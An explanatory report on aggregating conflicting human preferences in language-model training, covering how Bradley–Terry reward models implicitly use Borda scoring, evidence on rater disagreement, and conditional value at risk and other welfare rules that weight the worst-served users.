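# Risk-sensitive aggregation of human values in pluralistic alignment

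## How an AI learns from people who disagree

Risk-sensitive aggregation of human values is a proposed way to train AI systems that serve many people whose values conflict. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, shape a model's behaviour with judgements they collect from people. The usual methods combine those judgements into a single target that works roughly like an average, which can be high even when some people fare badly. Under the proposal, developers consider how satisfaction is distributed across the people a system serves and give extra weight to the least satisfied. This adapts an idea from finance, where investors judge a portfolio partly by its worst outcomes.

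### From comparisons to a reward

After its first round of training, on a vast body of text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with unrelated facts about the governor of Florida and an act on internet gambling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the techniques that turn such a model into an assistant. Developers now combine it with other kinds of training, including practice on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF handles qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and judgement, on which people's preferences often differ.

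*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, is the source of the standard recipe. The team hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers to prompts, then trained the model to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs in which one response was preferred to the other. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores how good a response is. Finally, it adjusted the language model to produce responses that score well.

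The recipe relies on comparisons because people recognise a good answer more easily than they can spell out what makes it good. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

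where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training sets the scores so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means making −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) as small as possible on average over all pairs. Only gaps matter. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction.

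The last step adjusts the policy, the rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its score without restraint ends up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The policy π maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

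where π₀ is the starting model and the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the price of drift.

In the ideal case, this problem has an exact solution, in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). Small differences in reward can then have large effects. If β is 0.1 and one response scores 0.2 above another, its probability relative to the other rises about sevenfold. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a seemingly minor distortion in the reward model can become a major one in the finished system.

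Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that DPO still uses the same formula implicitly and adds no theory of whose preferences count. The difficulty described next therefore applies to DPO too.

### What the reward becomes when annotators disagree

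The Bradley–Terry formula assigns each response one score and doesn't account for who is choosing. Suppose 70% of the choices between A and B go to A. A score gap of about 0.85 fits that figure equally well whether every annotator chooses A 70% of the time, or 70% of annotators always choose A and the rest always choose B. The scores can't distinguish these cases, although people lose out only in the second. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. For most comparisons, the team collected only one contractor's judgment to save money, so the data could seldom show which prompts the contractors disagreed on.

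Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to comparisons from a divided population ranks responses by their Borda score, given unlimited comparisons and a model flexible enough to give every response its own score. A response's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

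Fitting stops when no change to any single score would improve the predictions. At that point, each response's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so ranking the responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate.

An invented example shows which kind of response ranks highest. A prompt raises a contested question on which 55% of annotators lean towards yes and 45% towards no. The model has four candidate responses: a blunt yes, a blunt no, a careful compromise and a clumsy one.

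| Response | Place for the 55% | Place for the 45% | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt yes | 1st | 4th | 55% |
| Careful compromise | 2nd | 2nd | 67% |
| Clumsy compromise | 3rd | 3rd | 33% |
| Blunt no | 4th | 1st | 45% |

The careful compromise wins because nobody ranks it low, although it is nobody's favourite and a majority would pick the blunt yes over it in a direct contest. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and they note the classic complaint that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones.

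The case also exposes a weakness, which is that the ranking depends on which alternatives the developers happened to sample. Without the clumsy compromise in the pool, the blunt yes wins, with 55% against 50%, though no one's opinion has changed.

Some developers first reduce repeated judgements of a pair of responses to the majority's choice, discarding the size of the majority. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the table, the blunt yes would win all three of its contests and come first. Real reward models also don't meet the theorem's conditions, because one set of parameters has to score every response. Halpern and colleagues review proofs that such a model can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees which is better.

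### An average of ranks

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score equals the average, across people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking of the alternatives. This differs from average utility, where utility is a number for how well a response or a policy serves one person by that person's own values. Average utility depends on how much each person gains or loses, as well as on the order of their preferences.

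Their example is an assistant that helps high-school students with university admissions. The company asks its users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of the users come from wealthier families. For illustration, suppose also that mentioning the grant lowers each wealthier student's utility by 1 unit, because they have to read something irrelevant, and raises each poorer student's by 20. Mentioning it then raises average utility by 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 units. But four in five comparisons still favour leaving it out, so the trained assistant mentions the grant less.

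Favoring broadly acceptable answers therefore only partly protects a minority. It discourages responses that many people rank low, but does little to prevent a response that most people slightly prefer and that would seriously harm a few.

Borda scoring and average utility often rank responses the same way, and they always do if disagreement behaves like random error of the same kind for every response. When they differ, Borda scoring usually reduces the influence of very strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not consider this purely a defect, because a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could be dangerous. Developers also cannot switch to average utility with the data they have, because comparisons do not in general contain enough information to recover it.

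### Disagreement as part of the target

All this matters little if annotators disagree mainly through carelessness. The standard approach more or less assumes that they do, since it treats their labels as noisy measurements of one underlying quality. *Whose Gold?* (2026) tested this assumption on MultiPref, a dataset with separate labels from ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts. Both groups' labels ranked a handful of AI models in the same order, but the groups often disagreed on individual items, which are what a reward model trains on. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) gathers earlier arguments from language research that disagreement can come from ambiguous wording, subjective reading or a real difference in values, as well as from error.

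Pluralistic alignment treats such disagreement as part of what a model should capture. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralistic alignment. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates all three with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- **Overton pluralism** asks the model to present the whole range of reasonable answers: expand widely, expand with exemptions, keep cars where they are. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor decision creates false balance.
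- **Steerable pluralism** asks the model to answer faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies, such as that of people with limited mobility. Broad labels invite stereotypes.
- **Distributional pluralism** asks the model to give each answer as often as a chosen population would. If half of that population favours wide expansion, so should half of the model's answers.

A model can match a population's overall split of views and still serve a group within it badly. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, with 80% of one and 20% of the other in favour of an option. A model that swaps the two groups' views still matches the overall 50–50 split, but it misrepresents both groups.

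### How far people differ

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how the disagreement is distributed across social groups and what happens to it in training. The study appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotational awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, for a total of 27,375 ratings on a five-point scale. The responses came from a model without safety filtering, to give raters plenty to object to.

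Raters of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases. That figure counts any difference at all, including a single step on the scale, so it overstates how often values clash. The differences between groups are better evidence, because carelessness alone would not line up with who people are. A regression that took the participants' other traits into account found that:

- men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and 20.9% less stereotypically biased;
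- conservatives rated them as 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did, and 27% more emotionally aware;
- Black participants rated them as 58% more sensitive than White participants did, and 44% more emotionally aware;
- people aged 51 to 60 found them 40.6% less helpful than younger participants did.

Group membership explains only some of the disagreement. Agreement on toxicity within each group was also low, between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

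The team then used DPO to train seven small models on feedback from one group at a time. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic text than models trained on men's, and models trained on liberal or White feedback scored higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black feedback. The gaps were modest, about three to five percentage points, and another AI model did the scoring. These results show that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but not that Black or conservative users would be happier with the models that scored higher.

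Choices that look purely technical mattered more. Training on every individual rating, which preserves disagreement, reduced the study's toxicity score by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from training on the majority's judgment. Keeping only the responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by just 0.039. A five-point scale worked 22% better than a yes-or-no format, and DPO worked much better than GRPO, another training algorithm.

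Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains information worth preserving. Their results support keeping every rating over majority voting, but not over averaging, because replacing each response's ratings with their mean cut toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all. The fall in overall toxicity also doesn't show how the gains were distributed among the model's users. The sample was narrow, covering two wealthy countries and one family of topics, with few conservatives or older adults.

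In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that when annotators disagree, aligning a model to their average preference "may not be desirable", and that a minority's judgements might need more weight when the text affects that minority. They did not specify how much more weight to give or what rule should determine it.

Suppose one policy gives ninety out of a hundred people a utility of 10 and the other ten people 0, while a second policy gives everyone 8. The first has a higher average utility (9 versus 8), but the worst-served tenth do far better under the second. Should a system that serves all hundred people maximise the average, or a measure that gives extra weight to those it serves worst? One such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average utility of the worst-served fraction of people.

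## Conditional value at risk, applied to people

Banks and insurers use CVaR and similar measures to work out how much money to hold against future losses. To apply CVaR to people, we fix a policy and draw one of the people it serves at random, with equal probability. That person's utility, U, is a random variable even if the policy's effect on each individual is certain, because we don't know in advance who will be drawn. A developer would then look at the worst-served tenth of people, as a bank looks at the worst tenth of its possible years.

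Engineers had this idea well before it reached AI. Ogryczak and Śliwiński applied it to telecommunication networks in *On equitable approaches to resource allocation problems* (2002). They started from the minimax rule, which makes the worst result as good as possible, and replaced that result with the average of the worst results over a chosen share of demand. In *Fairness risk measures*, Williamson and Menon (2019) applied CVaR to the fairness of classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They draw a social group at random instead of a person, so their random variable is the classifier's average error on that group.

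### From the quantile to the tail average

Choose a tail level α between 0 and 1 and line people up from worst served to best served. The α-quantile, which finance calls value at risk (VaR), is the utility of the person who stands a fraction α of the way along the line. CVaR is the average utility of everyone up to that point. If q(t) is the quantile at level t, then

CVaR_α(U) = (1/α) × the integral of q(t) from t = 0 to t = α.

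For n people with utilities u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ, CVaR is (u₁ + … + u_k)/k whenever k = αn is a whole number. At α = 1 the tail is the whole population, so CVaR equals the mean. As α shrinks towards 0, CVaR approaches the lowest utility, and maximising it becomes maximin, the rule that makes the lowest utility as high as possible. Williamson and Menon connect these two cases to the philosophical debate between John Harsanyi, who defended the average, and John Rawls, who defended maximin.

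CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile. Many authors work with losses, so the worst outcomes are the highest values. They also use α for the share of outcomes outside the tail, so their α = 0.9 corresponds to α = 0.1 here.

### Three answers for a hundred people

Suppose 100 people fall into groups of 70, 20 and 10, and a model can give one of three answers to a prompt that matters to all of them.

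| Answer | Utility for the 70 | Utility for the 20 | Utility for the 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 7.2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 6.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

For answer A at α = 0.5, the worst-served fifty people are the twenty at 2, the ten at 5 and any twenty of the seventy at 9. Their utilities sum to 40 + 50 + 180 = 270, so CVaR is 270/50 = 5.4. The tail includes only some of the seventy people at 9, although all seventy are equally well off. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, warns that this detail sometimes causes confusion. Averaging everyone at or below the quantile would give 7.2, and averaging only those below it would give 3.

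The same calculation at other tail levels gives:

| Tail level α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | CVaR of C | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.20 | 6.50 | 5.00 | A |
| 0.65 | 6.23 | 6.23 | 5.00 | A and B tie |
| 0.5 | 5.40 | 6.00 | 5.00 | B |
| 0.3 | 3.00 | 5.33 | 5.00 | B |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | B and C tie |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | C |

When α is above 0.3, the tail under A contains all thirty people outside the large group and some of the seventy in it. Its CVaR is [0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 + (α − 0.3) × 9]/α, or 9 − 1.8/α. The same calculation for B gives 7 − 0.5/α. The two are equal when 2α = 1.3, so A is best above α = 0.65. Between 0.1 and 0.3, B's CVaR is 6 − 0.2/α, which equals C's constant 5 at α = 0.2. B is therefore best between 0.2 and 0.65, and C is best below 0.2.

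Value at risk is simpler, but it does not depend on how badly the people below the quantile fare. At α = 0.25, it equals 5 for both A and C, although A leaves twenty people at 2. If those twenty fell to −100, A's value at risk would still be 5.

Greater caution lowers the mean, from 7.2 for A to 6.5 for B and 5 for C. Williamson and Menon observed a similar trade-off when they trained classifiers on a synthetic dataset and on census records, with gender as the sensitive feature in the latter. They tried nine tail levels over 100 random splits of the data. As they put more weight on the worse-served group, accuracy fell and the gap between the groups' true positive rates narrowed.

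### A formula for training and a formula for distrust

Sorting people and averaging the bottom of the list is easy for a fixed policy. In training, however, the policy keeps changing, and so does the membership of the tail. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 removes the need to know who is in it. Agrawal, Doko and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Monetary Risk Measures in Linear Time*, give the version in which higher values are better:

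CVaR_α(U) = max over z of { z − (1/α) × E[max(0, z − U)] }.

Here z is a trial threshold, and the expectation E is the average shortfall below it, counting zero for anyone above. Raising z by a small amount adds that amount to the first term. It also increases the shortfall of everyone below z, which raises the subtracted term by the same amount times the fraction of people below z, divided by α. Raising z therefore increases the total until a fraction α of people are below it, so the best z is the α-quantile. For answer B at α = 0.5, that is 7. Ten people fall short of 7 by 3 and twenty fall short by 1, an average of 0.5 over all hundred. Dividing this average by α gives 1, and 7 − 1 = 6, as in the table.

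A developer can now maximise over the policy and z together. For any fixed z, the objective is an ordinary average over people, which standard training methods can estimate from random samples. But the estimate uses no information about people above z except that they are above it. With 200 annotators and α = 0.05, the tail average depends on ten people. In *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects*, Burgh and Melo (2026) derive error bounds for a broad class of such measures and find a general trade-off in which stronger protection against bad outcomes makes a good policy harder to learn from limited data.

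CVaR also has a dual form, which starts from the plain average, where each of n people has weight 1/n. An adversary who wants a low average may shift weight from some people to others, but may multiply nobody's weight by more than 1/α:

CVaR_α(U) = min Σ qᵢuᵢ, over all weights with 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn) and Σ qᵢ = 1.

The adversary does best by giving the worst-served people as much weight as the cap allows, which puts all the weight on exactly a fraction α of the population. At α = 0.5, the cap is twice the normal weight. Against answer A, the adversary doubles the weight of the twenty people at 2, the ten at 5 and twenty of those at 9, and gives the other fifty no weight. The weighted average is again 5.4 (0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 9).

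Royset explains the equivalence with two imaginary decision-makers who always arrive at the same number. Mr Averse trusts the probabilities and dislikes bad outcomes, while Ms Ambiguous is content with averages but suspects that the probabilities are wrong. A developer with no view about inequality could therefore adopt CVaR because annotators may not resemble users. If CVaR at α = 0.5 is 5.4, average utility will be at least 5.4 in any user population where no kind of person is more than twice as common as in the sample. By the same reasoning, any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population has an average utility no lower than CVaR. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) applies the same cap on reweighting to subgroups instead of individuals.

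This protection covers only the kinds of people who are in the sample. If none of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors shared a person's views, that person would start with a weight of zero, and multiplying it would still give zero.

### What the axioms claim about people

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed conditions that a sensible measure of financial risk should meet, and called measures that meet them coherent. CVaR is coherent. Burgh and Melo restate the conditions for a planner who allocates college places, job training or medical treatment. Each condition then becomes a claim about how to treat people.

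*Monotonicity* requires that if one policy leaves every person at least as well off as another does, it scores at least as high. Some natural measures fail this test, such as the mean minus twice the standard deviation. If half the population has utility 0 and the other half has utility 1, the score is 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5. Raising the better-off half to 2 lowers the score to 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, though nobody has lost anything. A developer using this measure could therefore improve the score by making people worse off.

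*Translation invariance* requires that giving everyone the same extra amount raises the score by that amount. It implies that a gap between two people matters just as much when both are thriving as when both are badly off, which many people would reject. Economists often use welfare criteria based on constant relative risk aversion, under which a given gap matters more among the badly off. Burgh and Melo point out that these criteria violate translation invariance.

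*Positive homogeneity* requires that multiplying everyone's utility by a positive constant multiplies the score by the same constant. This keeps a change of units from altering any ranking. It also makes the planner equally averse to inequality whether the stakes are trivial or grave. Williamson and Menon call the condition desirable but not essential, and Burgh and Melo accept that it may be too restrictive in some settings. The entropic risk measure, a common alternative, does not satisfy it.

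*Concavity* requires a blend of two policies to score at least as high as the average of their separate scores, which favours spreading a burden over concentrating it. If policy X gives ten people 0 and the other ninety 10, and policy Y does the same with a different ten at the bottom, a system that follows each policy half the time gives those twenty people an average of 5 each. At α = 0.15, CVaR rises from 3.3 under either policy to 5 under the blend. Value at risk falls from 10 to 5, so it fails the condition. Williamson and Menon add a practical reason for concavity in the group setting, which is that without it a developer could lower the measured risk by dividing people into finer groups.

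Coherence alone would let a planner favour particular people, but CVaR also satisfies *law invariance*, which requires two policies with the same distribution of utility to get the same score. Burgh and Melo identify this with anonymity, the usual impartiality requirement in welfare economics. Answer A leaves the group of 20 at the bottom. If a variant put twenty members of the large group there instead and moved the original twenty up to 9, CVaR would be the same at every α.

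This kind of impartiality stops a developer from favouring a group because it is the majority, and also from giving a group extra help because of past discrimination. A developer who wants to give such help has to add it separately. Williamson and Menon's framework allows this through the initial draw, for instance by picking one group with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1.

Many measures besides CVaR are coherent and law invariant. Royset reports a theorem that singles out CVaR using monotonicity, law invariance, a continuity condition and a requirement called "no reward for concentration". For a bank, this requirement means that investments which all fail in the same crisis earn no credit for diversification. For people, it means that harms to the same worst-served people count in full when added together. This is attractive for a system that answers many kinds of prompts,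 since the same users could lose out on each of them.

### The link to Lorenz curves

Economists who study inequality already draw CVaR in another form. Bellù and Liberati (2005), in *Social Welfare Analysis of Income Distributions*, a training module for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, explain the generalised Lorenz curve. To find its height at a fraction p, add up the incomes of the poorest fraction p and divide by the size of the whole population. CVaR divides the same sum by the number of people in the tail. With utility in place of income, therefore,

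height of the generalised Lorenz curve at α = α × CVaR_α(U).

Under answer B, the 50 worst-served people have a total utility of 300. Dividing by 50 gives a CVaR of 6, and dividing by 100 gives a curve height of 3. At α = 1, the curve's height equals the mean utility.

The ordinary Lorenz curve, which shows shares of total income, would be a poor guide here. Bellù and Liberati take five people with incomes of 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and cut the highest to 13. Everyone else's share rises, so the ordinary curve shows an improvement, even though one person has lost and nobody has gained. The generalised curve is unchanged for the first four people and ends lower, at a mean income of 8.6 instead of 9.

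In 1983 the economist Anthony Shorrocks proved a theorem that makes the generalised Lorenz curve important. If one distribution's curve is nowhere below another's, every planner who wants higher incomes and dislikes inequality will rank it at least as high. The simplest such planner adds up a function of each person's income that always rises with income, but ever more slowly. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) describe an earlier result of this kind as surprising, because economists had seen the Lorenz curve mainly as a description of inequality, not a judgement of which distribution is better.

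In risk theory, the same ordering is called second-order stochastic dominance. Giovagnoli and Wynn (2011), in *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings*, treat this match as one case of a general duality. According to Royset, every law-invariant coherent risk measure that meets some mild technical conditions is either a mixture of CVaRs at different tail levels or the worst case over a set of such mixtures. A policy with a higher CVaR at every α is therefore at least as good under all these measures, including the rank-weighted ones, which give each rank its own weight.

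Suppose the developer finds an answer D that gives the group of 70 a utility of 6.8 and the other 30 people a utility of 6. Compared with B, the group of 70 lose 0.2 each and ten of the others gain 2 each. D's mean is 6.56, compared with 6.5 for B, and its CVaR is higher at every tail level, so the developer can drop B without choosing α. The CVaR curves for A and D still cross at about α = 0.71, so the choice between them depends on how cautious the developer wants to be.

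The options available affect how often the measure changes the decision. Burgh and Melo tested this on two datasets. With data on college attendance, risk-averse objectives moved college places towards people with lower welfare, and the allocation differed substantially from the one that maximised the average. With data from a US job-training programme, a coherent risk measure left the planner's assignment unchanged.

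### Gains above the quantile

CVaR's main formal defect is that it gives no weight to anyone above the quantile. At α = 0.1, B scores 4 and C scores 5. If B gave the group of 70 a utility of 700 instead of 7, it would still score 4 and rank below C. CVaR is therefore only weakly monotonic, since an improvement for ninety people out of a hundred can't lower the score but may not raise it.

CVaR also leaves out losses among people above the tail. Starting from B, a policy could cut the other ninety people to 4, the level of the worst-served ten, without changing its CVaR at α = 0.1. In training, the objective would not reward serving these people well until they were about to enter the tail. RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which would limit the damage, but only by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

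Developers usually repair this by mixing CVaR with the mean:

score = (1 − λ) × mean + λ × CVaR_α, with λ between 0 and 1.

Royset calls this mixture a common choice, and *Fair Risk Optimization of Distributed Systems* (2025) uses it to keep the units of a system at similar levels of risk. The mixture is still coherent and law invariant, and a gain to any person raises the score as long as λ is below 1.

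With α = 0.1, the mixture gives A a score of 7.2 − 5.2λ, B a score of 6.5 − 2.5λ and C a score of 5. A is best when λ is below about 0.26, C is best above 0.6, and B is best in between. C is also best under CVaR alone. With the mixture, the developer has to justify the choice of λ as well as α.

The mixture also weakens the protection that motivated CVaR. Relative to a plain average, each person outside the tail has weight 1 − λ, and each person inside has weight 1 − λ + λ/α. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, these weights are 0.5 and 5.5. A policy could then take one unit of utility from someone in the tail and still score higher if people outside the tail gained more than eleven units in total.

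## Other ways to weight the worse-off

CVaR gives everyone in the tail the same weight and everyone above it none. In the running example, answer B gives 70 people a utility of 7, 20 people 6 and 10 people 4. At α = 0.3, B scores 5.33, the average over the 30 people with the lowest utilities. If the ten people at 4 each lost a unit and ten of the twenty at 6 each gained one, B would still score 5.33, although the worst-served people would be worse off. Several other rules also favour people who fare badly, but set the weights differently.

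### The worst-served person alone

Maximin picks C, whose lowest utility is 5, compared with 4 for B and 2 for A. Each answer's rank depends only on its worst-off person, so maximin would still choose C over a fourth answer that gave 99 people a utility of 10 and one person 4.9. In a large set of ratings, the lowest score may also come from someone who misread the question.

Leximin refines maximin by comparing the second-lowest utilities when the lowest are equal, then the third-lowest, and so on. This breaks ties but would not change the choice of C here. Minimax regret, a relative of maximin, instead measures how far each person falls short of the best outcome they could have had.

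### The entropic value

The entropic value replaces CVaR's sharp cut-off with weights that fall smoothly as utility rises:

V_β = −(1/β) × log(average of exp(−β × utility)).

exp(−β × utility) shrinks quickly as utility rises, so low utilities dominate the average. The logarithm then converts this average back into units of utility, so a policy that gives everyone 5 scores 5. As β approaches 0, the score approaches the mean, and as β grows, it approaches the lowest utility.

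At β = 1, A scores 3.58, B 5.82 and C 5.00, so B wins. A is best when β is below about 0.17, and C is best above about 2.27.

CVaR's imaginary adversary could shift weight between people up to a fixed cap. Here the adversary has no cap but is penalized for moving the weights away from equality, so it chooses weights proportional to exp(−β × utility). Under B at β = 1, the ten people at 4 get 62% of the total weight, the twenty at 6 get 17% and the seventy at 7 get 21%. Each person at 7 counts about a twentieth as much as each person at 4, but a gain to anyone still raises the score. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to choose among a language model's candidate responses.

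Economists call the same formula Kolm welfare. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, compare it with power means and rank weights as ways to allocate scarce resources, such as visits from health workers. They note that Kolm welfare is translation invariant, so the choice of zero point does not matter.

The choice of unit matters because a value of β has no meaning until someone has fixed the scale of the utilities. If a developer keeps β = 1 but divides all the utilities in the example by ten, the rule now picks A. If the developer multiplies them by ten instead, it picks C.

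### Power means and Nash welfare

Power means have the opposite weakness. For positive utilities, the power mean is

M_p = (average of utilityᵖ)^(1/p), with p no greater than 1.

At p = 1 this is the average, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. At p = 0 the formula is undefined, but its limit is the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n utilities. Economists call this Nash welfare. It is 6.28 for A, 6.42 for B and 5.00 for C, so B ranks first. A ranks first when p is above about 0.13, and C only when p is below about −10.

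Under Nash welfare, doubling anyone's utility raises the score by the same proportion, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 5 to 10. A small gain to someone at 2 counts 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at 9. Under the entropic value at β = 1, it counts about 1,100 times as much.

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two equal factions and three options. Each faction gets a reward of 1 from its own favourite, 0 from the other faction's favourite and ½ from a compromise. All three options average ½ and win equally often in pooled comparisons, so a single reward model can't distinguish them. Nash welfare favours the compromise, which scores ½, while each faction's favourite scores 0. But to use Nash welfare, the developer must record which faction made each comparison and learn the two sets of rewards separately.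 The other rules here that depend on how utility is distributed have the same requirement.

The power mean's weakness is that its rankings can depend on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every utility in the running example changes Nash welfare to 7.47 for A and 7.43 for B, which reverses the choice. A Bradley–Terry reward model has no natural zero, because only the gaps between its scores matter. A worse problem is that one person with a utility of exactly 0 reduces Nash welfare to 0, however well everyone else fares.

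Papers parameterize this family in different ways. *Optimal Voting* (2026) compares voting rules using the same p as this report. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) studies when a generative AI tool should ask for more information before answering. It uses a parameter γ that is 0 for the average, 1 for Nash welfare and infinite for maximin. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) infers the power from a decision-maker's choices. It works with losses, so its p rises from 1 for the average to infinity for the worst case.

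### Training a model on a power mean

*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) applies this family to RLHF with several objectives, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, each with its own reward model. When p = 1, a developer can train one policy per objective and combine them without further training. The best policy for any set of weights comes from multiplying the separate policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its objective's weight. This method does not work for other values of p.

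Their solution turns the hard problem into a series of easy ones. The developer chooses a required level c and defines a target set, which contains every combination of rewards whose power mean is at least c. Each round then has three steps:

1. Measure the current policy's average reward on each objective, minus the usual penalty for drift.
2. Find the nearest point in the target set and the direction that leads to it.
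3. Use that direction as the weights in an ordinary weighted average, and find the best policy for it.

Objectives that fall short gain weight in later rounds. In the maximin case, the target set requires a reward of at least c on every objective, so an objective that has already reached c gets no weight in the new direction.

Several groups can share the same reward models while each has its own weights, p and c, and hence its own target set. The developer can aim for the region where all the sets overlap, which Xiong and Singh call consensus, or minimise a combined measure of the distances to the sets. This measure has a setting that gives more influence to the group whose set is furthest away.

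They tested the method on Llama-2-7B, a small open model, using seven rounds and two objectives at a time. At p = 0.5, the method ended closer to the target than three alternatives in nine of ten settings. The alternative that came last in nine of the ten took powers of the rewards directly, so it had to replace negative rewards with zero because a power mean can't handle them.

Xiong and Singh's method had mixed results against MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that maximises the lowest reward. Its minimum reward was higher for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but lower for harmlessness and humour (1.097 against 1.146). With two groups, it came closer to the target than a variant of MaxMin-RLHF in seven of ten settings. These groups were different targets for the same off-the-shelf reward models, so the tests show that the optimisation can work but not that it serves real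 groups of people better.

### Weights that depend on rank

In the entropic value and the power means, a person's weight depends on that person's level of utility. Rank-weighted welfare, also known as generalised Gini welfare, uses only the person's place in the order. With utilities sorted from lowest to highest,

score = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0 and the weights sum to 1.

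Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on u₁ gives maximin. CVaR gives a weight of 1/(αn) to each of the αn worst-served people and 0 to everyone else.

The classic Gini weights fall in equal steps from the worst served person to the best served, or from 199/10,000 to 1/10,000 for a hundred people. The score is the lower utility of two people drawn at random, averaged over many draws, with the same person allowed to come up twice in a draw. It is 5.88 for A, 6.11 for B and 5.00 for C, so this rule also picks B.

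*Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) shows that every rule of this kind is a weighted average of points on the generalised Lorenz curve. CVaR uses only the point at α, so changes that leave the curve's height there the same do not affect it. *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2018) uses a stricter definition, which requires positive, strictly decreasing weights and so excludes CVaR. Under that definition, every gain raises the score, and so does every transfer from a better-served person to a worse-served one that leaves their order unchanged.

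A drawback of using ranks is that someone unaffected by a choice can change its result. Suppose three people have Gini weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, from worst-off to best-off. Policy A gives Ann a utility of 4 and Ben 8, while policy B gives Ann 5 and Ben 6. Cal gets the same under both. If Cal's utility is 0, B wins by 21/9 to 20/9. If it is 10, A wins by 54/9 to 53/9. Entropic values and power means avoid this because they rank policies by adding up a separate term for each person, so Cal's term cancels out.

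*Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?* (Sakamoto, 2021) reviews a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers that explains why each family has some such defect. Suppose a rule is impartial, counts every gain, meets a minimal equity condition and ignores unaffected people. Suppose also that its rankings stay the same when everyone's utility undergoes the same change of unit and zero point. Then the rule must be either the plain average or leximin. Any rule in between violates at least one of these conditions. Rank-weighted rules let unaffected people influence the ranking, entropic values depend on the unit, and power means depend on the zero point.

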